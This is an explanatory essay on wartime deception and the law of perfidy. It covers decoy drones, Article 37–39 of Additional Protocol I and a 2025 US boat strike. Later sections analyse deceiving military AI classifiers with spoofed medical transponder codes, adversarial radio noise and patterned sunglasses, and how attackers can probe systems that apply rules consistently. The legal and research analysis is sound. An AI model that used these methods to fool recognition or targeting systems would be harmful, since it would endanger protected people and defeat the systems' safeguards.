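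The largest use of decoys is in the air. Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones made of foam or wood into its long-range attacks. They carry a lens that reflects radar strongly, so on a radar screen they look much like an armed Shahed drone. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched, and gives their price as under $10,000 each. A Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

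If half the drones in an attack of 100 are decoys, a defender who can't tell them from the real ones and fires one $500,000 missile at each drone spends $25 million shooting at decoys that cost the attacker at most $500,000. The decoys work even if he knows that half the drones are harmless, and so isn't deceived in the ordinary sense, because he doesn't know which ones to ignore.

Ukraine's answer was to make the mistake cheaper. Its Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so the same 50 decoys now use up $125,000 of interceptors, probably less than the decoys cost to build. Better recognition would have helped as well, but the defender didn't have to wait for it. (Ukraine has also begun to build long-range decoys of its own, to wear down Russian air defences.)

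Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, also describes a deception that needed only a radio. In January 2025 the command post did not know who held a trench. Maurin pretended to be inside it and called for help on a channel the Russians were known to monitor. Two minutes later a drone showed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench. The command post learned from this who held the trench, and it used the trick again in later fighting.

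From this, Maurin argues that armies should design deceptions for the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers as well as for enemy commanders. Maurin calls the effect on classifiers a proposal, not an observed result, and discloses having founded a company that develops decoys. The caution is appropriate, because a radio call that fools a soldier doesn't show that software can be fooled, and Maurin expects that a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them. A false signature might then work only the first few times, or only take up an analyst's attention until he rejects it.

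American plans are at an earlier stage. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* quotes an army manual that still defines deception as misleading the enemy's decision-makers, though the article also discusses using decoys and false radio signals to disrupt the detection and classification that come before a decision. According to AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division have introduced small transmitters that make a unit appear to be somewhere else, hoping the enemy will attack the false position. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported in October that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the army's new concept of operations. That concept describes what the army intends to do and has not yet been tested against an enemy's sensors.

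### Knowledge, cost and the speed of the reply

The cases differ most in how much the deceiver knew about the system.

| Case | What the deceiver knew | What it cost | Documented gain | Defender's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | The exact network | Expert work and a few bytes | One malicious file delivered, in a permitted test | New network in use before publication |
| Striped trucks | That drones use machine vision | Paint, and being conspicuous to people | None so far | Retraining, with no details released |
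| Decoy drones | How an armed drone looks on radar | Under $10,000 each | Interceptors used up | Much cheaper interceptors |
| False radio call | That the enemy was listening | Almost nothing | Who held the trench | None reported; it worked again |

The Gmail researchers had exact knowledge of the network, so they could make a tiny change and calculate in advance that it would work. Whoever painted the trucks presumably had no copy of the drones' software, so they changed nearly everything a camera can see without knowing whether it would work. This method is much cruder, but it may confuse several networks, because the painted trucks look like nothing in the training images. A change designed for one network may stop working when the defender replaces that network, as Google did.

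The radio call required no knowledge of any classifier, and its result is the best documented of the four. Maurin watched the enemy respond within minutes, but the painters can't observe their target this way. If a drone passes over a striped truck, the driver can't know whether the software missed it, the operator preferred another target or the drone was being used to look for something else. The Russians could compare losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads, if they kept count, but commanders may well repaint their most exposed trucks first, which would make the paint look less effective than it is.

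Google could respond quickly because the attackers told it what they had done, helped design the defence and waited to publish. Google also controlled the network and could replace it everywhere at once. These conditions seldom hold in war. Ukraine has to discover a new pattern for itself, collect or simulate images of it, and get new software onto drones built by several manufacturers. The classifier's misses matter most but are the hardest to learn from, because it doesn't record a truck it fails to detect, so somebody has to go back through the video and find the truck by eye.

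## Permitted ruses and forbidden perfidy in the law of war

The law of war permits most deception between enemies. Armies may paint stripes on their trucks, launch foam drones that look armed on radar, and fake a call for help from a trench they do not occupy. The law forbids a small group of lies, most of which exploit the rules that protect civilians, the wounded and soldiers who have surrendered.

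The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Its Article 37 separates ruses from perfidy. A ruse misleads the enemy or tempts him to act recklessly, but it breaks no rule of the law of war and does not invite him to rely on that law's protection. The treaty's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts paint, nets and smoke as camouflage. Ruses are also lawful in civil wars, according to *Deception*, a chapter in the ICRC's study of customary law (the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, with or without a treaty).

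The treaty's examples of perfidy all involve a false claim to protected status. A soldier might pretend to surrender, to want to negotiate under a flag of truce, to be a civilian, or to be too badly wounded or sick to fight. He might also wear the uniform or emblem of the United Nations or a neutral country.

### What makes a deception perfidious

Article 37 defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by such acts. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of an online legal guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists four conditions, all of which an act must meet to be prohibited.

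The deceiver has to invite trust. A soldier whose uniform is so muddy that the enemy takes him for a farmer has invited nothing, while one who changes into a farmer's clothes and waves has. The Red Cross study, which CCDCOE quotes, finds the essence of perfidy in "the invitation to obtain and then breach the adversary's confidence". (The negotiators of 1977 had a human adversary in mind, and deception aimed only at software raises a separate problem.)

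The trust must also concern protection under the law of war. An officer who walks out to meet a flag of truce believes the law protects him, and a patrol that finds a wounded enemy believes the law forbids shooting him. Trust based on friendship, ordinary morality or another body of law does not count. Neither does a sentry's trust in a man wearing the uniform of the sentry's army, because the sentry holds his fire to spare a comrade and isn't thinking about legal protection.

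A deception is perfidious only if the deceiver intends to betray the trust he invites. If a soldier surrenders sincerely and an hour later grabs a rifle because he sees a chance to escape, he loses his protection by fighting again, but his surrender was not perfidious.

Finally, the deception must cause someone harm. A soldier who plays dead only to survive until the enemy moves on breaks no rule. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, notes that Article 37 does not ban perfidy as such, and that the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban when states negotiated the treaty. The result can look arbitrary. If two soldiers each raise their hands in surrender, wait for a patrol to come close and open fire, but only one hits anyone, only that soldier has violated Article 37. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for punishing attempts, which would make the crime depend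 less on whether the attacker hits anyone.

Damage to property does not count as harm under Article 37. A saboteur in civilian clothes who blows up an empty bridge does not violate the article, though he may lose the right to prisoner-of-war status if he is captured.

States disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. The treaty prohibits capture by perfidy, but the United States has not ratified it and holds that customary law prohibits only killing and wounding by perfidy. The ICRC holds that customary law covers capture too. The International Criminal Court can try perfidious acts as a war crime only if they kill or wound, as a commentary reproduced by Case Matrix Network explains.

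In July 2008, soldiers in Colombia posing as aid workers persuaded FARC guerrillas to put fifteen hostages on a helicopter, then overpowered the two guerrillas who came aboard. They killed nobody. The operation was probably unlawful if custom forbids capture by perfidy, but lawful on the American view that it does not. Almost all governments and human rights organisations accepted the operation, which gives the American view some support, although people who welcome the release of hostages may not be expressing an opinion about the law.

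### Emblems, flags and uniforms

Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other protective signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions provide for. It also forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and the emblem that protects cultural property, and any unauthorised use of the UN emblem. Misuse is a violation even if it harms nobody, so an army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck to prevent air attacks breaks the rule whether or not any aircraft comes. One of the Colombian soldiers wore a red cross during the rescue, and the country's president later apologised for this but defended the rest of the operation.

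Article 39 restricts the use of uniforms, flags and military emblems. Soldiers may not use those of neutral states at all, or the enemy's while attacking or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". The article does not change the existing rules on spies and on flags at sea.

| Rule | What it forbids | Does anyone have to come to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | Killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by betraying his trust in legal protection | Yes |
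| Article 38 | Misusing the red cross, the flag of truce and other protective signs | No |
| Article 39 | Using neutral uniforms at all, or enemy uniforms in attacks or to help military operations | No |

Article 39 restricts the use of enemy uniforms more strictly than earlier practice did. In December 1944, German commandos under Otto Skorzeny put on American uniforms and went behind American lines. An American military court acquitted Skorzeny after the war, and some lawyers concluded that soldiers may wear enemy uniform as long as they do not fight in it. Commentators cited by Case Matrix Network reject the case as a standard because the published analysis of the acquittal ignored both the drafting history of the older rule and the conditions of modern conflict. Article 39 makes the question easier because it prohibits wearing enemy uniform to favour a military operation, which includes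 infiltrating enemy lines to prepare for an offensive. A state bound by the treaty therefore could not lawfully repeat Skorzeny's plan, even if its soldiers never fired a shot.

### Deceptions close to the line

A soldier in uniform who moves into a crowded city is harder to find, but he has not pretended to be a civilian. He breaks a different rule if he uses the residents as a shield. If he puts on a delivery driver's jacket, walks up to a checkpoint and shoots the guard, he has killed by perfidy. Many guerrillas fall between these cases because they fight in everyday clothes but don't hide their weapons, which show that they are fighters. Article 44 of Additional Protocol I accepts that some fighters cannot always distinguish themselves from civilians. It exempts them from the charge of perfidy if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying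 for an attack.

A commander who raises a white flag only to gain time for reinforcements breaks Article 38 immediately. He also breaks Article 37 if his men shoot the officer who comes out to negotiate, because they used the officer's trust in the flag to kill him. If the commander instead takes the flag down and attacks openly that evening, the link between the lie and the deaths is much weaker, and a prosecutor would have trouble showing that he killed "by resort to perfidy".

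Forged radio orders are usually lawful. Suppose a battalion obeys a forged order from its general to retreat and walks into an ambush. The soldiers trusted their general rather than the law of war, so the forgery is misinformation, which the treaty lists as an example of a ruse. But if the false message announces a ceasefire, and the soldiers leave their trenches because they believe the law now protects them, killing them is perfidy. Using the transmitter to imitate a medical aircraft's identification signal violates Article 38 regardless of the outcome.

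An older custom still allows a warship to approach under a false flag, even a neutral one, if it shows its true colours before it attacks. In October 1914 the German cruiser *Emden* entered the harbour of Penang with a dummy fourth funnel that made it look British, and raised the German flag before opening fire. Military aircraft have no such privilege under a widely used Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which classes feigning civilian status as perfidy and gives the example of a military plane painted with civilian markings.

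### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed all eleven people aboard. President Trump announced the strike the same day. *US disguised military aircraft used in boat strikes* reports that he described the dead as members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal organisation. The attack began a long campaign against boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Completes 65th Lethal Strike on Suspected Smuggling Boat* (2026) put the total at 65 strikes in June, and Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported another on 30 November.

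The question of perfidy arose in January 2026, when two newspapers described the aircraft that carried out the first attack. *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, a New York Times report by Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, cites officials who knew about the operation and said that the plane had civilian-looking paint, carried its munitions inside the fuselage and flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. The boat turned back towards Venezuela, apparently after they saw the plane, and the Americans then attacked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, adds that the plane had a crew and fired from a launch tube. The plane belonged to a fleet of air force planes in civilian colours, and one official said that it had been painted that way before anyone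 planned this operation.

Nine people died in the first strike. Two survivors climbed onto the wreckage and waved, and a second strike killed them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that he had looked for signs of surrender and seen none.

The plane's exact appearance is still unclear. Three people told the Times that it was not the usual military grey and had no military markings, but officials would not describe it further. Around the time of the strike, plane-spotters posted pictures of a white Boeing 737 with a blue stripe, apparently a military plane without markings, at an airport in the US Virgin Islands. *Perfidious planes*, a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, quotes a commentator who suggests the plane may instead have been a navy P-8A patrol aircraft that flight-tracking data placed in the area. The P-8A is also based on the 737 and is normally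 mostly white. If it carried out the attack, "looked civilian" might mean little more than "was not grey". But the P-8A's usual colour would not explain the missing markings, and the officials who spoke to the Post described an air force plane.

Both newspapers reported that the transponder was broadcasting a military identity. Anyone with a suitable receiver could have learned that the plane was military, although the people on the boat probably didn't have one.

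#### Whether there was a war

Perfidy is a crime only in an armed conflict. The administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with a secret list of 24 gangs and cartels because the president has determined that it is. A detailed analysis in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, rejects this. An armed conflict between a state and a non-state group requires an organised armed group and violence of a certain intensity, and the analysis finds neither. On this view, the ban on perfidy never applied, and the strike violated the victims' right to life under peacetime law regardless of how the plane was painted. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) likewise calls the boat strikes extrajudicial executions.

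*Perfidious planes* notes that the newspapers' own experts deny there was a war, and that a charge of perfidy makes no sense without one. That is correct, but the experts make the charge conditionally. They argue that even if the administration is right about the war, its lawyers still have to explain the plane. The prior question of whether there was a war also matters more for the people who died, because without an armed conflict, repainting the plane in military grey would not have made killing them lawful.

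#### The case for perfidy and the replies

Steven Lepper, a retired major general and formerly the US Air Force's second most senior lawyer, told the Times that the strike was a war crime under the standards for armed conflict if the paint disguised the plane's military nature and the plane came close enough to trick people into failing to flee or surrender. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer who advised special operations forces, said the answer depended on how the crew used the plane. In his view, they could lawfully arm a disguised plane for self-defence, for example on a hostage rescue, but could not rely on its civilian look to carry out an attack. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual supports both lawyers, as it lists feigning civilian status and then attacking as an example of perfidy.

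The strongest reply is that the Americans may not have intended to deceive the crew. Just Security and *Perfidious planes* both ask what they could have gained from a disguise. The boat could not outrun an aircraft, and nobody has reported that it carried weapons able to hit one. If the crew posed no danger and could not escape, the Americans had little reason to lull them. The reported history of the paint also suggests that nobody disguised the plane for this attack.

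These points make deliberate deception less likely but don't exclude it. A commander can pick a plane to exploit a disguise it already has. Smugglers who see a warplane may throw their cargo overboard or jump into the sea, and a planner might want to prevent that even if the smugglers cannot escape. Just Security itself finds it hard to see any operational merit in using a civilian-looking plane, so the choice still needs an explanation. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that all its aircraft undergo legal review, but the Pentagon has not explained why commanders chose this one.

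*Perfidious planes* treats the transponder signal as clear evidence that nobody meant to feign civilian status, since Venezuelan forces or well-equipped smugglers might have picked it up. The Times had reported a day before the strike that cartels were importing scanners to detect government drones. But an air crew can identify itself honestly to everyone with a receiver, perhaps to avoid being shot down by its own side, while expecting the people in a small boat to judge the plane by its paint. The signal is therefore much weaker evidence against a plan to deceive the people in the boat than against a plan to deceive everyone.

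The same post makes better use of an earlier Times article, in which a source said that the people on the boat had spotted a "military aircraft" following them. If they knew it was a military aircraft, the paint did not deceive them, and the Americans did not kill them through misplaced trust. Their turn for home fits this account, but it would also fit a belief that the plane was an unarmed coast guard patrol, which smugglers would flee without expecting it to bomb them. Nobody on the boat survived, so they cannot be asked which they believed.

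The prosecution faces a further difficulty because perfidy exploits a belief about protection under the law of war. This was the first strike of the campaign, and people who did not know that anyone considered them to be at war probably had no beliefs about that law. They may have assumed only that planes do not attack boats in peacetime.

Just Security offers another, weaker defence. The ban does not cover property, so the attack might fall outside it if the target was the boat and its cargo and the deaths were incidental. But the deaths were part of the purpose if the Post was right in reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved an operation to kill the passengers as well as sink the boat and destroy the drugs.

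On the reported facts, a court could not convict anyone of perfidy without further evidence of intent. It might be easier to apply the rule, widely accepted by states, that only military aircraft may carry out attacks in war. The British, Canadian and German manuals require military aircraft to bear military markings, so a plane without them would break this rule whatever its crew intended. Just Security considers such a breach possible if there was a war and if the rule extends to wars against non-state groups. The Harvard experts thought it did not. The American manual defines military aircraft more loosely, although an air force document it cites requires markings in combat. The Times reports that the military has since used recognisable military aircraft for these attacks.

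### Why the law forbids these lies and permits others

The usual justification, which *Treachery and Perfidy* also gives, is that soldiers who suspect abuse stop respecting the people whom the law protects. The argument can be made more exact. Suppose a patrol sees an enemy raise his hands. Let *q* be the share of such gestures that are false, *B* the value that the patrol places on sparing someone who is really surrendering, and *C* the harm that it suffers when it trusts a false surrender. By its own reckoning, holding fire is worthwhile when

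(1 − *q*)*B* > *qC*, or equivalently *q* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

If the patrol gives the harm from one false surrender the same weight as the benefit of sparing nine genuine ones, holding fire is worthwhile only while fewer than one surrender in ten is false. The legal duty to spare people who surrender still applies beyond that point, but soldiers who expect to die for obeying a rule are less likely to obey it. A soldier who fakes a surrender to win one ambush therefore endangers everyone who later tries to surrender, including his own comrades.

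An enemy who has fired at too many inflatable decoy tanks becomes suspicious of tanks, and may waste time checking them or let a real one pass. His suspicion does not endanger anyone who is out of the fight. So one way to test a deception is to ask what the enemy will do once he stops believing signals of that kind. By this test, the law forbids deceptions that would make it irrational for him to spare people who are surrendering, wounded or civilian. It has no reason to forbid those that would only make him waste ammunition or hesitate to attack.

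The account explains most of the treaty's examples. It also explains why Article 38 applies even when nobody is injured, since one ammunition truck with a red cross on it gives pilots a reason to doubt every ambulance. But the account fits some of the rules badly. Article 37 covers only a fake surrender that succeeds, yet a failed one damages trust nearly as much, because the patrol that survives it will tell others. Nor does Article 37 cover a saboteur dressed as a farmer, who gives guards a reason to fear farmers. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the law is meant to prevent malicious claims to protection from eroding it, and that it currently fails to do so. The negotiators' reason for restraint supports that criticism. They stopped short of an absolute ban because states would not accept one, and nobody has shown that the lies they left out are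 harmless.

Elsewhere the law is stricter than the account requires. If soldiers learn that the enemy wears their uniform, they will challenge or even shoot their own comrades. Those comrades are already lawful targets for the enemy, so nobody with protected status is in more danger, but Article 39 still restricts the practice. At sea the law is less strict than the account requires. It allows a warship to approach under a neutral flag, which gives its enemies a reason to distrust neutral merchant ships.

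### Honour and unequal armies

An older explanation for the ban on perfidy is that it is dishonourable. *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) traces the prohibition to ideas of chivalry and honourable combat that were once much broader than the modern rule. The signers of the American Declaration of Independence accused the king of perfidy over his mercenaries' conduct, and the US Navy's legal handbook still links the ban to "military honour". On this view, killing a man by betraying his trust is wrong even if nobody finds out and no future surrender becomes less credible.

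Honour accounts better for the element of intent and for the discomfort people feel about fighting in an enemy's uniform. It also explains why the *Emden* had to raise its own flag before firing. It does not explain well how much the law permits. Shooting a sleeping man from under a camouflage net is a lawful ruse, though not a chivalrous one. Enemies who despise each other may share no code of honour, but both have wounded soldiers to protect. Honour probably explains where the rule came from, but the need to preserve restraint better explains which lies states have agreed to forbid.

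Critics can object that these rules favor rich armies. Permitted ruses such as elaborate mock operations and decoys that imitate an aircraft's radar echo cost money. Posing as a civilian costs almost nothing, and for guerrillas facing drones and tanks it may be the only disguise that works. Requiring them to wear uniforms or show their rifles can effectively guarantee that they lose.

Article 44 makes a concession to irregular fighters, and some opponents of the treaty attacked it as too kind to them. *A Response to Douglas J. Feith* (Solf, 1987) answers one such essay, titled "Law in the Service of Terror". Solf quotes the argument that the treaty had faults no reservation could remedy and that some of its provisions risked introducing political elements. Each camp thinks the treaty favours the other, but that does not prove it fair. Strong armies also have an interest in civilian disguise.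 Colombia used it against guerrillas, and the US Air Force reportedly keeps a fleet of planes for it.

The rule against perfidy does burden weaker forces more. But when fighters disguise themselves as delivery drivers, checkpoint guards learn to fear men in delivery jackets, most of whom are real drivers. In a guerrilla war, the civilians this endangers are usually the guerrillas' own neighbours.

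## Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

The diplomats who drafted the rule against perfidy in the 1970s assumed that the one deceived would be a person. Software can now make some of the decisions they had in mind, such as whether to fire on an ambulance. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), the legal researchers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine how an enemy could exploit this.

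An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles broadcast recognised humanitarian transponder codes, they move like a medical evacuation, and their digital signatures match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy "medical" and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label and holds fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release armed drones that cause casualties among the unprepared defenders. No soldier on the defending side has looked at the convoy and mistaken it for ambulances.

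Broadcasting false medical codes probably breaks Article 38 of Additional Protocol I even if it isn't perfidy. But that article covers only recognised emblems, signs and signals, and civilians have none. If the convoy had imitated a line of family cars and the software had let it pass as civilian, Article 38 would not apply. Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy therefore matters most for protecting ordinary civilians.

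### Confidence as a human state

Under Article 37, a perfidious act is meant to lead an adversary "to believe" that legal protection applies. The argument that the convoy did not commit perfidy has three premises: perfidy requires someone to form a belief, software cannot form beliefs, and the convoy deceived only software. If all three are true, an element of the offence is missing, however many people the drones killed.

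Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that an AI system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible" under current understandings. The paper cites the lawyer William Boothby's example of a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag. An enemy who raises the flag and then attacks has exploited the program, but the weapon never trusted him. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred the same reading, arguing that machines only execute their programming. Velenczei and Kwik have since endorsed the opposite conclusion about the convoy. They still hold that software believes nothing, but they now argue from the purpose of the rule.

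In *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, argues that perfidy must involve human trust. The American statute on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price argues that an adversary can be one soldier or a whole army, but not a tank or a computer. Current law also leaves decisions about legal protection to the commander.

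Price was responding to a split among the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 manual on how international law applies to cyber operations. In a case they discussed, attackers target an enemy commander's pacemaker with malicious software that falsely identifies itself as coming from a medical source. The enemy's computer network accepts the software, and the commander has a heart attack. The majority considered this perfidy because the attackers had betrayed the confidence of a computer system. The others replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement". The manual's introduction says that it expresses only the experts' opinions, so the majority view is not a binding rule. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, which analyses a killing with a hacked insulin pump, sets out both views without choosing between them.

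Price compares three versions of the pacemaker attack. In the first, the device installs a false update automatically. In the second, the owder must approve the update on a phone, and does. In the third, the device normally requires the owner's approval, but the malicious software disables that requirement. The deaths are the same, yet Price counts only the second version as perfidy. Price admits that this looks arbitrary, but replies that the victims were lawful targets and that the wrong in perfidy is the deception. On this view, a killing that deceives no person gives people no reason to trust each other's signals less.

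The pacemaker is a poor test, however, because the trust it depends on hardly concerns protection under the law of war. A pacemaker accepts an update because the sender appears to be authorised, just as it would in peacetime. Even an owner who approves the update is trusting the manufacturer, not thinking about whom the law of war protects. In the convoy case, by contrast, the weapons held fire only because their designers had built in a rule about medical vehicles. A lawyer can therefore disagree with the majority about the pacemaker and still regard the convoy deception as perfidious.

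### Hiding among civilian software

Price also objects that an extended rule would be unworkable. A soldier can hide in a city without pretending to be a civilian, but cyberspace is entirely artificial and mostly civilian. Private companies own over 90% of its networks and infrastructure, and civilian networks carry about 98% of US government communications. Malicious software avoids detection by resembling the harmless code around it, most of which is civilian. If blending in there is the same as feigning civilian status, a ban on deceiving software in this way would prohibit most cyber weapons, and Price expects states would ignore it.

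Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, disagrees in *Cyber Perfidy*, arguing that the law already bans disguising malicious software as ordinary civilian software when that software is essential to normal civilian activity, such as critical parts of operating systems and security software. States would still be free to disguise a cyber weapon as something less important.

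Article 37's narrow scope also weakens Price's objection. The article doesn't cover damage to property, and CCDCOE notes that it also excludes operations whose effects stay in cyberspace. Price's example of a weapon that needed concealment is Stuxnet, a program built to attack centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Wrecking centrifuges does not violate Article 37, however well the program imitates civilian software. Extending the article to deceived software would restrict only operations that hurt or capture people, so armed forces would lose much less than Price fears. The objection is also weak on a highway, where a vehicle can hide under trees without broadcasting a medical code.

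Price also thinks military computer systems should be treated like passwords. Soldiers may use the enemy's passwords because every army is expected to guard its own, but the law restricts their use of enemy flags and uniforms, which would be useless if armies hid them or kept changing them. The comparison with passwords is reasonable for a private log-in, but a medical transponder code is more like a flag, since it works only if the enemy can recognise it. Price's own reasoning therefore supports protecting such codes from abuse, even when only a machine reads them.

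### Reliance without belief

White, Kwik and Velenczei reject the premise that perfidy requires a belief. They say that, for legal purposes, a system relies on a signal if the signal makes it do what the duty to protect requires. A system that labels a convoy "medical" and therefore cancels an otherwise lawful attack has relied on the signal. They define AI-to-AI perfidy as simulating a protected cue, aiming it at the enemy's recognition system, inducing that system to comply with the law, and exploiting that compliance to harm people. The intent must still come from the people who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system.

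They base this reading on the rule's purpose, which is to preserve restraint. After the convoy's attack, the defenders would have good reason to stop honouring medical codes, and the crews and patients of real ambulances would suffer whether the convoy had fooled a person or a program. After a pacemaker attack, the enemy would probably make its officials' devices harder to update, which would not put ambulances in more danger. Price's claim that deceiving software leaves trust between people intact is therefore plausible for the pacemaker but wrong for the convoy.

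The wording of the law is a bigger obstacle. One answer is that software carries out a human decision made in advance. A commander who orders sentries never to fire on a red cross has already decided how they should treat ambulances, and so has a commander who deploys a weapon with the same rule. So White, Kwik and Velenczei treat such software as an extension of human decision-making. But a sentry following a standing order also forms a belief about the particular convoy he sees, and on their own account the software does not. Their reading is therefore a reasonable interpretation of a state's duties under the treaty, but a weaker basis for convicting someone under criminal provisions that refer to "persons".

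In practice, the convoy will often have deceived a person as well as the software. The Tallinn experts agreed that the deceived person and the victim can be different people. In one of their examples, a unit emails a false offer to surrender and then ambushes the troops sent to accept it. This is perfidy even if those troops never heard of the email, because it deceived whoever sent them. If even one officer had let the convoy pass because of the word "medical" on a screen, the convoy would have deceived a person and met Price's requirement.

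Defining reliance by behaviour has its own problem, because a machine may respond to a false claim of protection exactly as it does to camouflage. Suppose designers train a gun to recognise only enemy tanks and ignore everything else. If an enemy disguises a tank as an ambulance, the gun doesn't fire, but it also wouldn't have fired if the tank had been under a camouflage net. Because the gun has no label for protected vehicles, its behaviour doesn't show whether it held fire because the tank looked like an ambulance or only because it didn't look like a tank. Price's problem of separating posing from hiding therefore also arises on land. A court would have to consider what the deceiver intended, which is easier to establish if he painted a red cross on the tank.

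### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei warn that requiring a human victim would create a "compliance paradox", in which the more faithfully a system respects protected status, the more easily an enemy can exploit it.

Suppose that 200 genuine medical convoys and 10 false ones pass a weapon system that can't tell them apart. If it holds fire on 99% of convoys with medical signals, it attacks 2 genuine ones and lets about 10 false ones through. If its owners reduce the figure to 50%, it attacks 100 genuine convoys and lets 5 false ones through. In general, if the system holds fire on a share *h* of *G* genuine convoys and *F* false ones, it attacks (1 − *h*)*G* genuine convoys and lets *hF* false ones through. For each additional false convoy it stops, it attacks *G*/*F* more genuine ones, or 20 in this example. Reducing both errors requires evidence that distinguishes genuine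 convoys from false ones.

Some lawyers suggest that AI systems may be harder to deceive than soldiers because they feel no fear or pity, but White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the systems' consistency makes them vulnerable. An enemy can probe a system that always applies the same rule and learn exactly what makes it hold fire. He can then equip a whole fleet of vehicles with a trick that works against one system, whereas a soldier who fakes a surrender risks his life each time.

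The paradox describes the incentives correctly, but it doesn't show that the rule on perfidy must address them. Price also foresees that armies might avoid systems that distinguish civilians from fighters better than people do, or loosen the systems' standards. Price would respond by widening the rule on emblems to cover images designed to look like an emblem to a machine, as well as apparently authoritative signs, such as an email address at the Red Cross's domain. (The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether the existing rule covers such an address.) This would protect medical staff and aid workers without requiring courts to decide what software can believe. But it would leave a gap for civilians, who have no emblem to imitate, so the rule wouldn't cover a deceiver who makes a machine label his soldiers "civilian".

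### Disguises that only a machine can read

The convoy might not need a medical code. White, Kwik and Velenczei suggest that an attacker could broadcast a signal that seems to be random noise but makes the enemy's model output "medical convoy". This would be an adversarial example made of radio signals instead of pixels. Article 38 as it stands would be hard to apply, because the signal uses no recognised sign. It is also unclear whether noise can "invite" confidence when it means nothing to anybody. A white flag invites confidence because both sides know what it means.

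They answer that an attacker who deliberately designs an input to make the enemy's system treat a target as protected, and then exploits this, has done the same wrong as one who displays a false emblem. This is convincing on intent, because an attacker computing such noise would normally have to specify the label he wanted, as the researchers did when they chose "ostrich". A prosecutor who obtained the program could show that the attacker had specified "medical".

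The trick may damage protection less than a false emblem would, because once the defenders discover it, they can retrain the model and continue to trust real medical codes. Until then, they know only that a convoy labelled "medical" has killed their soldiers, and they may distrust real medical convoys as a result.

#### When the deceiver cannot see the label

In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines soldiers of an army called Beta who wear specially patterned sunglasses that make an enemy's autonomous tank label them as Red Cross staff. Beta's engineers can't see the tank's output, so they know only that it doesn't fire at soldiers who wear the glasses.

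Kwik distinguishes between wanting a protected label and wanting any label other than "soldier". Intent to betray trust in legal protection is harder to prove in the second case. As far as Beta knows, the tank may be classifying its soldiers as bushes, in which case the glasses are ordinary camouflage. But Beta may have good reason to suspect that the label is a protected one. If its engineers tried the glasses on ten similar models and nine labelled the wearers "Red Cross", they would struggle to claim that they didn't expect the tank to do the same. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what standard of recklessness or foreseeability should apply to systems that might discover such tactics. A recklessness standard would not fit easily with Article 37, which requires "intent to betray".

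#### When software only advises

If an operator cancels a strike because deceived software made her think the target is protected, Kwik finds it easier to call the deception perfidy. It also meets Price's test, because the enemy has deceived a person.

But requiring a human victim makes the legality of a deception depend on what the enemy's computer displays. If the screen shows "medical convoy, do not engage", the operator forms a belief about protection. If the software silently removes the convoy from a list of targets, she may never know that it exists. The deceiver sends the same signals in both cases and may be unable to find out which display the enemy uses. This is a serious drawback because Price wants the definition of perfidy to give soldiers adequate notice of which deceptions are illegal.

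Deceiving a person through a screen is not always perfidy. CCDCOE describes a hypothetical state that hacks its enemy's force-tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two armies. The enemy's pilots call off an air strike because the system shows their own troops at the target, and soldiers on the ground die without air support. This is not perfidy because the hackers, like an enemy who wears the uniform of a sentry's own army, have not exploited trust in legal protection.

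Kwik raises a closer case, in which a surveillance system falsely reports dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, and its owner cancels a strike because it seems likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it puts no civilians in danger. It could still be perfidy if an officer believed the report and held back to protect the supposed civilians, and the soldiers in the compound used the delay to kill.

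### When a countermeasure becomes an attack

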